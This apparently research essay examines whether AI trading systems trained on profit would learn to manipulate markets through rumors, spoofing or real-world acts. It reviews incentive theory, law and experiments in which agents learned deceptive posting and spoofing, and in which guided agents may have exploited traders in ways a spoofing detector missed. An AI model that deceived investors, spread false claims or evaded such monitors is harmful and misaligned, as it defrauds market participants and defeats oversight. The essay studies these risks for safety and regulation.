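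Cost restrains people too, and AI lowers some costs far more than others. A language model can write a hundred plausible posts in minutes, but closing a factory costs about the same whether a person or an AI plans it. In the profit condition, the smallest effect worth paying for rises with the square root of the cost, so if an act becomes 99% cheaper, a trader can profit from a version that is only a tenth as effective. Cost will therefore restrain AI systems and their owners less than before when they influence events by spreading information, and about as much as before when they do so by physical means. It restrains the system itself only if the firm subtracts the cost from the profit it uses to train or evaluate the system.

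Many investors would also lose more than they gained from a disaster. Jackson and Mitts cite a 2003 study which concluded that war with Iraq would reduce the value of American shares by 10%. Someone with $500,000 in a fund that tracks the whole market would lose $50,000, enough to wipe out the profit from a modest bet on defense companies. This restraint depends on which losses the trader counts. An AI system that manages matched long and short positions may have no exposure to the market as a whole, and its reward does not include its owners' pensions. The firm's partners and clients may well care about such losses, but they can restrain the system only if they know what it is doing.

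A firm that runs an AI trading system has almost the same reason to protect its reputation as a human trader, because clients and brokers can refuse to deal with it. The AI system itself has no career to protect, and if it publishes under pseudonyms, it can drop a discredited one, as human manipulators do. Trading anonymously is harder. A Tel Aviv exchange official told Globes that a short seller has to sign a share-lending agreement with a member of the exchange, which makes the seller's identity visible to the regulator. An AI system normally trades through accounts its owner has opened, so its trades put the owner's reputation at risk.

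A large scheme usually needs several people, and any of them can refuse, demand a share or talk to the police. GSO needed lawyers and a willing borrower for its Hovnanian deal, and Gould and Drew betrayed each other repeatedly. An AI system may need fewer people because it can do the research, write the messages and place the trades itself. Copies of the same system could divide the work, and they might be less likely than human colleagues to object. The restraint still applies when a person has to approve a payment or carry out a physical task, but only if that person understands what the task is for, since someone who receives one ordinary-looking instruction may see nothing to report.

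Finally, most people would not burn down a factory for $2 million even if they were certain to get away with it. A measure of trading profit does not reflect this aversion, so a network trained only on prices and profits would not have it. A language model that its developer trained to refuse harmful requests may behave as if it had the aversion. The employees of a trading firm have ordinary consciences, but they cannot stop a plan that none of them has noticed.

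### Punishment

The threat of prison can deter a person from a crime that a company facing only a fine would commit. Suppose a trader would gain $2 million from arson and has a 10% chance of being convicted. Many people would refuse because of the prison sentence alone. A company that faced only a fine, and cared only about money, would go ahead unless the fine was more than $20 million.

An AI system can't go to prison, and a fine affects what it learns only if someone feeds the fine back into its training. This is difficult because fines can come years after the conduct they punish. Reliant shut down power plants in June 2000 and paid penalties in 2003 and 2007. A system judged on daily profit would probably have been retired long before either payment. The threat of being switched off also wouldn't deter a system unless its training gave it some reason to avoid that.

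An AI's chance of being detected may also differ from a human's. The 9/11 Commission's staff observed that nobody can trade securities in American markets without leaving records the SEC can easily get. This applies to machines too. But investigators cleared the suspicious trades of September 2001 because each one fitted a legitimate strategy, and if a system buys thousands of puts a week, almost any of them would fit a legitimate strategy. Jackson and Mitts also describe *shadow trading*, in which informed traders avoid the obvious company and trade something linked to it, such as a fund that holds its shares.

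### What the law forbids

In the United States, section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibit manipulation and deception in connection with buying or selling securities. The SEC or an injured investor must prove *scienter*, a guilty state of mind, which in most courts can include recklessness. Criminal securities fraud carries up to 25 years in prison. In commodity and derivatives markets, the traditional manipulation offense requires that the trader meant to influence the price. Since 2011, the CFTC has also been able to act against reckless deception.

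The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, a version of which Britain kept after leaving the EU, depends less on the trader's state of mind. It covers trades, orders and "any other behaviour" that gives misleading signals about an asset or holds its price at an artificial level. Someone who spreads false information breaks the rules if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false, though criminal charges generally require more than that.

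Neither system is aimed mainly at people who change the event itself. Jackson and Mitts note that American law on informed trading focuses on company insiders, the people they tip off, and those who get information by deceit. Someone who buys puts and then attacks the company may be none of these, in which case the main deterrent is the law against the attack. If the act is otherwise legal, such as skipping an interest payment or closing a mill, the trader may face no clear prohibition.

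An older rule limits how much a person can gain from a harmful event. In eighteenth-century Britain, people gambled by buying insurance on the lives of strangers, which gave them a reason to want the strangers dead. The Life Assurance Act of 1774 voided such policies and limited the payout on other policies to the value of the buyer's interest in the insured person's life. A lender owed £1,000 could insure the borrower's life for that amount but no more, so if the borrower died, the lender recovered the debt without making a profit.

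This rule would restrain an AI as well as it restrains a person, because it does not depend on anyone's intentions or fears. But securities markets mostly have no equivalent. Anyone can buy a put on a company without owning its shares. One exception is an EU rule that since 2012 has banned buying credit default swaps on European governments' debt without a related exposure to protect. Extending such a rule to every market would also stop investors from shorting companies like Enron and Wirecard.

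### Proving intent when nobody planned the strategy

When a trader uses an ordinary trading program, a court can look for intent in the instructions for building it. In the first American criminal conviction for *spoofing* (placing orders one plans to cancel, to mislead other traders), the programmer testified that the trader, Michael Coscia, had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy." A network that learns its own strategy may do so without any such instruction.

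*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case close to information-based manipulation. A firm trains a network to make money from shares, and gives it market data, news and a Twitter account. The network becomes profitable, but it also starts retweeting news articles before and after its trades, and nobody can tell why. Then a share it often trades crashes, the network makes a profit, and investors sue because some of the retweets were false. The designer replies, truthfully, that he asked only for profit and never expected the network to use the account that way. He would not meet a legal test of intent to mislead investors, and the network has no intent that a court would recognize.

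*Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, by Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), extends the argument to systems that discover old or new forms of market abuse without instruction. In a summary of the article, Azzutti and Stiehl warn that liability based on intent and causation may fail when a system is both autonomous and opaque. Under the EU's civil rules, intent is probably less of a problem than causation, because those rules often focus on the behavior's effect on the market.

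The usual reply is that somebody chose to run the system and can be held responsible for it. Employers are already liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, including many deliberate ones. Bathaee quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that a customer made ill by bad wine could sue the tavern's owner, even if the owner never told the server to sell that customer the wine. Bathaee would apply a similar rule to autonomous AI in settings where a failure could harm many others, such as highly interconnected markets. In less dangerous settings, he would ask whether the firm had been careless in testing, limiting or monitoring the system. In the retweeting case, the court would ask whether it was reasonable to let the program post at all.

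This approach also removes a bad incentive. If liability depends only on intent, a firm is legally safer when it knows less about how its system makes money. Under Bathaee's proposal, running a system that nobody understands would count against the firm.

Bathaee opposes making firms liable for all harm regardless of care. He argues that firms can't take precautions against behavior they can't predict, and that the risk of liability would keep small firms out of the market. The first objection is weaker for attempts to influence events outside markets than for trading strategies. A firm may be unable to predict which orders its trading program will place, but it can decide whether the program needs a social media account.

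Courts could already hold some careless firms liable. Bathaee suggests that a trader who sees signs of spoofing and chooses not to investigate may count as willfully blind. But he concedes that his full proposal would require changing a wide range of laws. The gap is widest in criminal law, which usually requires a guilty mind and provides the punishment people fear most. Newer AI agents that write out their reasoning may leave evidence closer to the emails used to convict human traders, although the written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading.

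Liability also deters only firms that expect to be caught. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* gives reasons to doubt that European enforcement makes wrongdoers bear the cost of manipulation by AI. One reason is that trading is spread across countries and venues, which makes abuse hard to detect.

### Regulators in 2026

British regulators had not written separate rules for trading agents by mid-2026. A parliamentary committee had charged the Bank of England with waiting to see what happened. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, defended it on April 1 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She wrote that the Bank's rules apply whatever technology a firm uses and that the Bank was keeping this approach under review. In her assessment, firms had not yet adopted AI agents in a way that threatened the financial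 system, but the risk could grow quickly. The Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

Breeden (2026) sounded more urgent three months later in *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on June 30. She said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human was unlikely to be able to check every action. Trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. She suggested that better governance and clearer accountability might be necessary, and that the Bank of England could explore whether agents' objectives should take account of public policy.

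Breeden also raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Her main concern about trading agents was that many might react to the same trigger and make a crisis worse, especially if their goals drifted from those their owners had set. Because a kill switch acts only on trading, it could stop an agent from profiting from a false story but could not retract the story or reopen a factory that had closed.

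## Does an AI system trained on trading profit have this incentive?

Suppose a firm trains an AI system to maximize trading profit and gives it a social media account. Someone who says that the system has an incentive to spread false rumors could mean any of three things:

1. Rumors would raise the profit that the firm asked for.
2. Training would reward the system for spreading rumors.
3. The trained system would actually spread them.

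Even if a trading system could raise the firm's profits by spreading rumors once deployed, training may not reward it for doing so or teach it to. If the firm trains the system entirely on old market data, training never rewards a rumor, because a rumor can't change past prices. If the firm trains it in the live market, a successful rumor would earn a reward, but the system may never try one and so never learn that it works.

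Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, draw almost the same distinctions. They call an incentive *present* if the behavior would improve the system's performance, *revealed* if the system would learn the behavior given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the system does it.

### What the objective favors

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to check the first claim without knowing how the system learns. It uses a *causal influence diagram*, which has one node for the agent's decision, one for its utility (the quantity it should maximize) and others for relevant things in the world. An arrow runs from one node to another wherever the first directly affects the second. The paper proves that a diagram allows an incentive to control an event exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision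 to the event and on to the utility.

For a trading system, the utility is profit. The system's position makes its profit depend on the event, and its action space lets its decisions affect the event.

Suppose a system can only place orders and has sold a manufacturer's shares short. Its profit depends on its position and the share price, both of which its orders affect. A fire at the manufacturer's factory would also affect the share price, and therefore the system's profit. But its orders can't affect whether a fire happens, so the system has no incentive to control the fire, however large its position. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the fire has only *value of control*, which means the system would gain if it could decide whether the fire happened.

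The system's orders can move the share price, and the share price affects the system's profit, so trade-based manipulation remains possible. If the company is financially weak, a lower share price can also contribute to a default, which can affect the system's profit too.

If the system can also post text, its posts can influence investors' beliefs, and through them the share price and the system's profit. If the company is a bank, the posts can also influence depositors, who may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. Adding this one tool makes both information-based and action-based manipulation possible.

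Some tools give an AI system little or no ability to influence events. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a language model that learns to look up information before it forecasts prediction market outcomes. Searching has almost no effect on the events being forecast. The proposed next step, letting such models build their own quantitative models in an isolated environment, would not enable them to influence the events either.

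Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams have limits. The diagrams show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. They would show a path from posts to profit even if the posts moved the price by only a hundredth of a cent, which would matter little. The designer also has to know the real causal links to draw them correctly, and might wrongly assume that a search tool cannot submit a form or leave a comment. Relationships that change over time are hard to draw, and a trading system changes some of them itself. Shorting an airline, for example, links the airline's misfortunes to the system's own profit until it buys the shares back.

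### Four ways to train for profit

The second claim depends on how the firm trains the system. Four methods can all serve the same profit objective:

| Training method | What the system can change during training | Outside influence that training can reward |
|---|---|---|
| A price predictor learns from records, and another program trades on its forecasts | Nothing | None |
| A trading policy (a rule for choosing actions) learns by backtest | Its own simulated holdings and perhaps the prices it pays | None |
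| A trading policy learns in a simulator that reacts | Whatever the simulator's builders made responsive | Only the kinds that the simulator includes |
| A trading policy keeps learning in the live market | The real world | Any kind that the system tries and that pays off soon enough to count |

Suppose the records include a day when a share fell from $50 to $30 after a fire. A system that was short that day earns $20 a share, and training makes it more likely to go short in similar conditions. If the system could also "post" a rumor during the backtest, the share would still fall to $30, and the system would still earn $20. Rumors might coincide with good trades a few times by luck, but on average they would earn nothing extra.

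In symbols, let *a* be what the system does and *h* be what happens in the world. The average profit that each kind of training measures is

Training on records: the sum over *h* of P(*h*) × profit(*a*, *h*)

Training live: the sum over *h* of P(*h* given *a*) × profit(*a*, *h*)

A system influences an event when its action changes the event's probability. In the formula for records, that probability is the same for every action, so training cannot reward influence.

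Reinforcement learning does not change this. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a language model on prediction-market questions and news headlines. The paper estimates that the model's bets would have returned more than 10% in simulated trading on Polymarket. But the training compared the model's forecasts with outcomes that those forecasts could not have affected.

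One exception would be a system trained on a log of what a human trader did and earned, including the trader's public posts. If the log came from someone like Andrew Left, it would show posts followed by price moves and profitable sales. Training on it could reward the system for copying those posts, because they influenced people when the trader wrote them.

Even a backtest that lets orders move prices can quickly undo the effect. In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) replayed an hour of recorded orders and inserted purchases twice as large as the best available offer. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its historical path, because the recorded orders did not respond to the purchases. When they placed a large order among 100 simple simulated traders who responded to it, the price settled at a new level. They could not say which result was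 more realistic, because nobody can observe what a real market would have done without the order.

A system trained among those simulated traders could learn to move prices but not to spread rumors, because the simulated traders don't read. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which some traders were language models that all read the same commentary. Neutral commentary did little harm, but misleading commentary made prices less accurate than in a market of uninformed traders alone, and the loss of accuracy grew with the language models' share of the market. The commentary was supplied as part of the experiment, but if a trading system in training could write it, the simulator could reward that system for misleading the other traders.

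Hall's two imaginary networks differ in the same way. Val learns from historical data, so its training cannot reward it for causing a shock, but Flo's training could.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a system that only makes forecasts can influence events once people act on its forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Forecasts of share prices can also change those prices, because people trade on them.

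Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for a share. Suppose a widely read system forecasts the chance that a share's price will rise. If it forecasts 50%, the real chance is 70%, and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the real chance by 2 points.

A forecast of 70% makes the real chance 74%. If the firm retrains the system on the new results, the system forecasts 74%, which makes the real chance 74.8%. Repeated retraining brings the forecast to 75%, where it matches the real chance. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast *performatively stable*.

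If the firm measures squared error, however, the forecast that scores best is about 83%, not 75%, even though the real chance would then be only 77%. The exaggeration puts the forecast further from the real chance, but it also makes the outcome more certain and so easier to predict, and the expected error falls from about 0.188 to 0.183. A forecast that scores best when its own effect on the outcome is included is called *performatively optimal*.

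The learning method determines which of these forecasts the system makes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) compares methods that use the same scoring rule. One method treats each outcome as fixed and adjusts the forecast towards whatever would have scored better, which leads to a forecast of 75% under suitable conditions. Another tries different forecasts and favors those that scored well, as reinforcement learning usually does. This leads to 83%, because each forecast's score includes the effect the forecast had on the outcome.

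Retraining therefore doesn't reward influence, but it doesn't prevent it either, because the 75% forecast still makes the share more likely to rise. Retraining can even make the forecasts worse, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which it settles on the forecast with the largest expected error.

Training on profit creates a different problem from training on accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers who use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the numbers they chose, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate once readers had reacted. A system scored on squared error would do equally well with 10% or 90%, because both are accurate and equally confident. But a system trained on profit would have an incentive to forecast 90% if it had shorted the bank's shares.

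An AI system's forecasting record might not reveal this preference. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape events while making forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

Oesterheld and colleagues also find that, in their model of a prediction market, a trader with a small share of the capital does best by forecasting almost accurately. The market's forecast affects the outcome in this model, and each trader's influence on the forecast depends on their share of the capital. But the result covers only influence through the forecast, and someone with access to the thermometer in Paris would have needed very little capital to change the outcome directly.

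### When selection rewards what training ignores

A firm might try to avoid the problem by training its system on immediate profit alone. The system would then get no reward today for spreading a rumor that raises profit tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues tested whether a system trained this way stays short-sighted.

In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. In each round, it can cooperate, which lowers its score by half a point immediately but raises it by a full point in the next round. Its training counts only the current round, so it should never cooperate. When they trained it by ordinary reinforcement learning, it almost never cooperated.

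They then added an *outer loop*, a second process that trained many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. At regular intervals, it replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. When the population was large, the learners often came to cooperate, even though each one's training still counted only the current round. A forecasting test, in which a worse prediction made a later one easier, gave similar results.

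Part of the explanation is that the outer loop compares learners after several rounds, when they have already benefited from earlier cooperation. But cooperation also appeared when the outer loop selected learners after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is still benefiting from that earlier cooperation when the outer loop compares scores.

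The same correlation can mislead a learner without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, and again counted only the current round's reward. The learner cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only because the researchers had chosen unusual starting conditions. Rewarding only one step therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behavior, though short-sighted training is still a serious proposal for preventing multi-step schemes, as in *MONA* (2025).

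A more realistic experiment simulated a news service. Showing readers an article increased their interest in similar articles, and readers who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. These changes could make the audience more predictable and so improve the recommender's accuracy. They occurred with or without the outer loop, but the loop made the audience change faster and changed readers' interests more overall. It had this effect only among learners that were at least 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker learners could not improve their accuracy by changing their audience.

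A trading firm usually has an outer loop that selects among its trading systems, even if nobody has programmed one. Suppose it runs fifty systems, gives more money to those that made the most in the last quarter, and shuts down the worst. Each system may be trained only on the next minute's profit, but the quarterly comparison includes the effects of everything that raised profit over those three months, including anything the systems posted. Managers who don't know why a system was profitable could therefore select one that misleads investors.

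Selection pressure may be weaker in a real market than in the experiments, where each learner had its own copy of the environment and kept the benefits of its behavior. Fifty systems trading in one market share the effects of each other's actions. If one system drives down the price of a stock that all fifty have shorted equally, they all gain the same amount, and its ranking does not improve. Selection favors that system only if it has a larger stake than the others. Krueger and colleagues used a similar idea as a remedy. They rotated learners between environments so that each learner's successor collected the benefit. This removed most of the unwanted behavior in the small tests but did not work in the news service.

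Later work extends the argument to people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that common training methods can implicitly reward a system for changing what its users want, and that shortening the horizon only partly solves the problem.

### What the trained system would do

The third claim is about what the system has learned, which the training reward does not fully determine. A system may learn narrow habits that happened to earn profits in training, or learn to seek profit by any available means.

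The argument that training produces only narrow trading habits is strongest for a network that reads prices and outputs orders. Such a network doesn't need to represent factories or newspapers. Even if it learned to worsen crashes in a simulator, it probably learned a pattern of selling, and giving it an email account would not enable it to write convincing rumors. A language model trained on backtests might also learn only to read company accounts more carefully and choose better bet sizes.

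The case for broad profit-seeking is stronger for language models, because their earlier training covers rumors, short selling and bank runs. Profit training might make such a model's analysis more careful, or it might give the model a general tendency to do whatever raises the profit figure. A backtest cannot distinguish these outcomes, because good trading is the only legitimate way to raise profit in one, and posting online cannot move the recorded prices. The difference would appear only after the firm gave the model a way to act outside the market.

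A system could therefore try to influence events even if its training never rewarded influence. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a model may pursue a different objective in new situations, even when its training set the right incentives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a related danger in models that seek the approval of whatever grades them. They can behave well under supervision, but they have no reason to follow their developers' intentions when no grader is present. A profit-seeking trading system would differ somewhat because it would still have a profit figure to maximize after deployment, and more ways to increase it.

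Experiments outside finance show that language models learn to influence people when training rewards it. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating the rest properly. A trading firm that checked a random sample of its system's messages could easily miss similar behavior.

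In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized models for success with simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Deception increased even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. Sales are similar to trading profit as a goal because a model can increase either by changing what people believe.

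These results support the third claim for a language model that can post text and learns live or in a simulator with realistic readers. They are much weaker evidence about a model trained only on records, because both experiments rewarded the models for their effect on an audience. Experiments with trading agents provide more direct evidence.

A model that starts with narrow habits may lose them if it keeps learning after deployment. Suppose it shorts a company and posts an honest but mistaken warning about the company's accounts. The share price falls, the model makes money, and training makes similar posts more likely, even though the model had no plan to mislead anyone.

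## When would a trading agent discover and use an outside route?

A trading system could learn in three ways that it can profit from a rumor, a missed payment or a closed power plant. It could try different actions and repeat the profitable ones, use a model of the world to predict what its actions would cause, or recall from its training text how people have profited this way.

### Trial and error

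A system can learn an outside route by trial and error only if one of its actions can lead to the event, the reward arrives soon enough for training to credit that action, and the system tries the action often enough to distinguish its effect from luck.

The longer a rumor takes to affect a price, the more attempts a trading agent needs to distinguish the effect from chance. Suppose a false rumor lowers a share price by 0.1%, and the price typically moves by about 2% a day for other reasons. If unrelated movements have a typical size *s* and the rumor has an effect *e*, the effect stands out by two standard errors after about (2*s*/*e*)² attempts. When the whole effect appears within a minute, unrelated movements are only about 0.1%, so about four rumors are enough. The agent needs about 1,600 rumors when the effect takes a day, and about 100,000 when it takes three months, with each attempt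 lasting three months.

If a factory fire cut the share price by 40%, the effect would be large enough to detect after one fire. But the system would have to cause a fire before it could learn anything from one, and a network that explores by choosing actions at random is very unlikely to complete a scheme with many steps. If a scheme takes ten particular actions and the network has a 1% chance of picking the right action at each step, it will complete the scheme about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

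Simulators can run years of trading quickly, so an agent can learn strategies that take a long time to produce a return. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) simulated one large investor among 20,000 small ones who tended to follow recent price movements. A search program adjusted the large investor's network and judged it only on its final return after 2,000 trading days, or about eight years. The network learned a cycle of about 222 days in which it bought shares, pushed up the price by buying and selling at the same time, sold gradually, and waited for the price to settle. Its average return was 37.7%.

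Zhou and colleagues built in a rule that simultaneous buying and selling raises the price, but the cycles continued when they removed it. A real trading firm could not repeatedly run eight-year trials, and the network could learn from this simulator only how orders affect prices.

### Planning and recall

A system that plans can choose an action it has never tried if its model of the world connects that action to its profit. The plan will work only if the model is accurate enough. Rare or slow events pose no special obstacle, because the system can compare the likely results of acting and not acting without waiting to see either.

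GSO combined planning with memory when it adapted iHeart's intentional default into a deal with a different borrower, Hovnanian. GSO couldn't practice on Hovnanian first. A system learning by trial and error would have needed to find the whole deal by chance, and a reward based on daily profit would have given it almost no information during the ten months the deal took to arrange.

Plans fail when the model they rely on is wrong. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) compares planning with trial and error in a simulated market where a trader could profit by buying steadily and then selling everything at once. The planner was given the form of the rule linking orders to prices but had to estimate its parameters from 500 sample orders. The trial-and-error learner was given no information about the rule and had 500 practice rounds.

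At moderate volatility, the learner made a small profit, while the planner made a much larger loss. At low volatility, a planner with 5,000 sample orders did better than the learner. When volatility was estimated from Microsoft's shares, which put it at more than five times the moderate level, no method made a statistically significant profit, not even the two that knew the true rule.

The learner's success is less impressive because its reward formula favored trading in one direction. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed a sign in the formula, the learner switched from steady buying to steady selling. The planner's losses are more informative, because it had the right kind of model and still lost money due to poor estimates. With 500 sample orders at moderate volatility, it estimated one of the rule's parameters at 0.79 when the true value was 0.1. A system planning to spread a rumor would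 have to predict how journalists, investors and the company would react, which is much harder than estimating how orders move a price.

To recall and reuse a scheme, a language model must have read about it, recognize a similar situation and have the tools to copy it. Court documents set out the Hovnanian plan step by step, and news reports explain how somebody may have heated a thermometer in Paris. But the best-documented schemes are often ones that failed or that regulators and exchanges have since made harder. The swap industry, for example, changed its contract terms after Hovnanian. A system that only copied old schemes would often fail, but one that could also plan might adapt them.

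Recall can also help with the hardest part of trial and error, which is finding something worth trying. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word sequences, so a network choosing words at random would almost never write a convincing rumor. A language model can write one on its first attempt. Even if it does so in only one practice run in a thousand, a million runs would produce about 1,000 rumors that could be rewarded in training.

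### Byrd's experiment with social media posts

David Byrd, a computer scientist at Bowdoin College, trained a trading agent by reinforcement learning and let it control a language model that posted on a simulated social media feed (*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, 2025).

The simulated market replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight companies and one fund from five trading days. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose two numbers. One set how many shares to buy or sell, within a limit of 1,000 shares held or sold short. The other, from −1 to 1, set the mood of a post. Byrd's program turned this number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and prompted a small language model, Llama 3.2, to write an opinionated stock analyst's post in that mood. The agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value since its last action and included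 no term for the posts.

A second trader, a fixed program, read a random sample of recent posts from the feed about once a minute. It used another language model to label each post positive, neutral or negative, and traded on the assumption that the price would follow the prevailing mood. Llama had written the rest of the feed in advance, based on the real orders.

Byrd ran 180 trials in which the two traders shared the market but the agent could not post, and another 180 in which it could. These were the agent's average daily profits:

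| Shares traded | Without posting | With posting |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | $570 | $893 |
| AMD | $437 | $1,200 |
| Amazon | $773 | $1,086 |
| Google | $742 | $299 |
| Intel | $95 | $117 |
| Nvidia | $751 | $1,273 |
| Palantir | $33 | −$15 |
| S&P 500 fund | $568 | $1,032 |
| Tesla | $826 | $1,344 |
| **Average** | **$533** | **$803** |

Posting raised the agent's average profit by about 50%, and the reader's average loss grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to set the mood of its posts so that the reader's trades helped the agent. He does not report which moods the agent chose before it bought or sold, so we can't tell whether it mostly praised shares it owned, attacked shares it had sold short, or used a less familiar strategy.

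After the agent chose a very positive mood, Llama wrote a post saying that Apple was about to experience a "MAJOR MOONSHOT". In another post, it accused other traders of a pump-and-dump scheme and described a sale of 10,000 shares that had not happened. The agent had only chosen a number for the mood and Llama had only followed a prompt, so the system published a false claim about a company without either part planning to deceive anyone.

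The experiment met all the requirements for learning by trial and error. The agent directly controlled the posts, the reader reacted within about a minute, and the agent produced about 150,000 posts. A slower scheme would have been much harder to learn because Byrd's training method gave each step 1% less weight than the one before. With 30-second steps, a profit that arrived an hour later would count for about 30% of its value, and one that arrived a full trading day later would count for about 0.04%.

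Byrd also removed most of the difficulty of finding the route. He replaced the work of discovering social media, opening an account and learning to write with a single control, and the agent only had to learn which way to adjust it. A firm that connects a trading network to a language model might unintentionally build much the same control.

### How strong is Byrd's evidence?

The 50% figure is uncertain because profits varied widely. If the trials were independent, the $270 difference would be about 1.4 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance. Both sets of trials used the same five days, so a day-by-day comparison might give a clearer answer, but Byrd does not report one.

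He also tested the agent on the same hour of trading it had trained on. In an earlier test without the reader, the agent made more than $500 a day on hours it had seen but only about $20 on new ones, so it had learned a lot about those hours. Nobody knows whether its posting would help on a new day.

The source of the extra money is also unclear. The agent made $270 more per day when it could post, but the reader lost only about $2.50 more. The rest could have come from the replayed orders, which cannot react to anything. For example, the reader's trades could have moved the price and let the agent profit at the expense of those orders. But the agent added only about two posts a minute to a feed that already received 100 or more, so its influence on the reader may have been small. A useful control would have let the agent post to a feed that nobody read, because if its profit still rose,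 the posts were not the cause.

The reader was also unusually easy to influence because it never learned to rely less on the feed. Byrd suggests replacing it with a reader that could learn to ignore manipulated posts.

More capable models would not necessarily be harder to mislead. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* tested language models in a simulated market, where they traded in the right direction every time when they read neutral commentary. When all the commentary claimed that the share was overvalued, Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. The commentary also told the models to use a lower estimate, so they may have been following instructions as much as believing a false story.

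In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) found that three other language models each sold an entire holding after reading one fake headline. They also sold after reading the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. As more traders use language models to read the news, an agent that learns to post may find a larger and more predictable audience than human investors.

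### Manipulation through orders alone

There is stronger evidence that profit-seeking systems learn to manipulate markets through orders, where the link between act and reward is usually shorter.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models spoofing on a small grid. Each square represents a different mix of two contracts, and a blocked square means the trader can't find anyone to trade with. A spoofing order can move the block. From one square, the trader can reach the most profitable position in two steps by spoofing, compared with four by trading honestly.

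The grid's rules already specified the effects of spoofing, and the program calculated the best strategy from them. The result therefore shows that spoofing can be the best strategy, not that a system would discover it. When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the fine for each manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, only honest trading remained optimal. Making spoofing less reliable deterred it less, and it was still optimal in some squares when it succeeded only one time in ten. The fine in their model was certain and immediate, unlike most real fines.

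In *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022), a trading agent discovered spoofing by trial and error. The agent could buy immediately, place a bid slightly below the market price, move or cancel its bids, sell, or do nothing. None of these actions is improper by itself. The simulated market included ten fast traders that predicted price movements from the bids and offers in the order book. After ten simulated days of training on profit, the agent had learned to place bids that made demand look stronger than it was, which led the fast traders to push up the price of shares the agent already owned.

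Byrd then tried to prevent this with a recognizer, a network that detects spoofing in sequences of 20 actions. He trained it on the behavior of a spoofing program he had written. On more than 500,000 new sequences, it wrongly flagged 36 and missed one. He used it to guide new agents, either by reducing an agent's reward for a profitable trade when its recent actions looked like spoofing, or by making the agent less likely to choose an action that would complete such a pattern.

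| Trader | Average daily profit | Recognizer's score (0 to 1) | Average loss of a fast trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Learning agent unable to place or cancel waiting bids | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Spoofing program | $48,627 | 0.842 | $158,853 |
| Unrestricted learning agent | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Agent with guided rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
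| Agent with guided choices | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

Guidance reduced the agent's profit by about two-thirds. Byrd counts this as a success because the agent still made about forty times as much as the honest program, and the recognizer rarely detected anything like spoofing.

In the last column, fast traders lost about fifty times as much to the guided agents as to the honest program. The guided agents may have found another way to exploit these traders, one the recognizer had not been trained on. The results cannot rule this out because Byrd defines spoofing in the experiment by the recognizer's score, and he acknowledges that guidance can prevent only what the recognizer detects. Misleading posts would be harder to detect than spoofing, because whether a post is misleading depends on facts about the company as well as on the pattern of the agent's actions.

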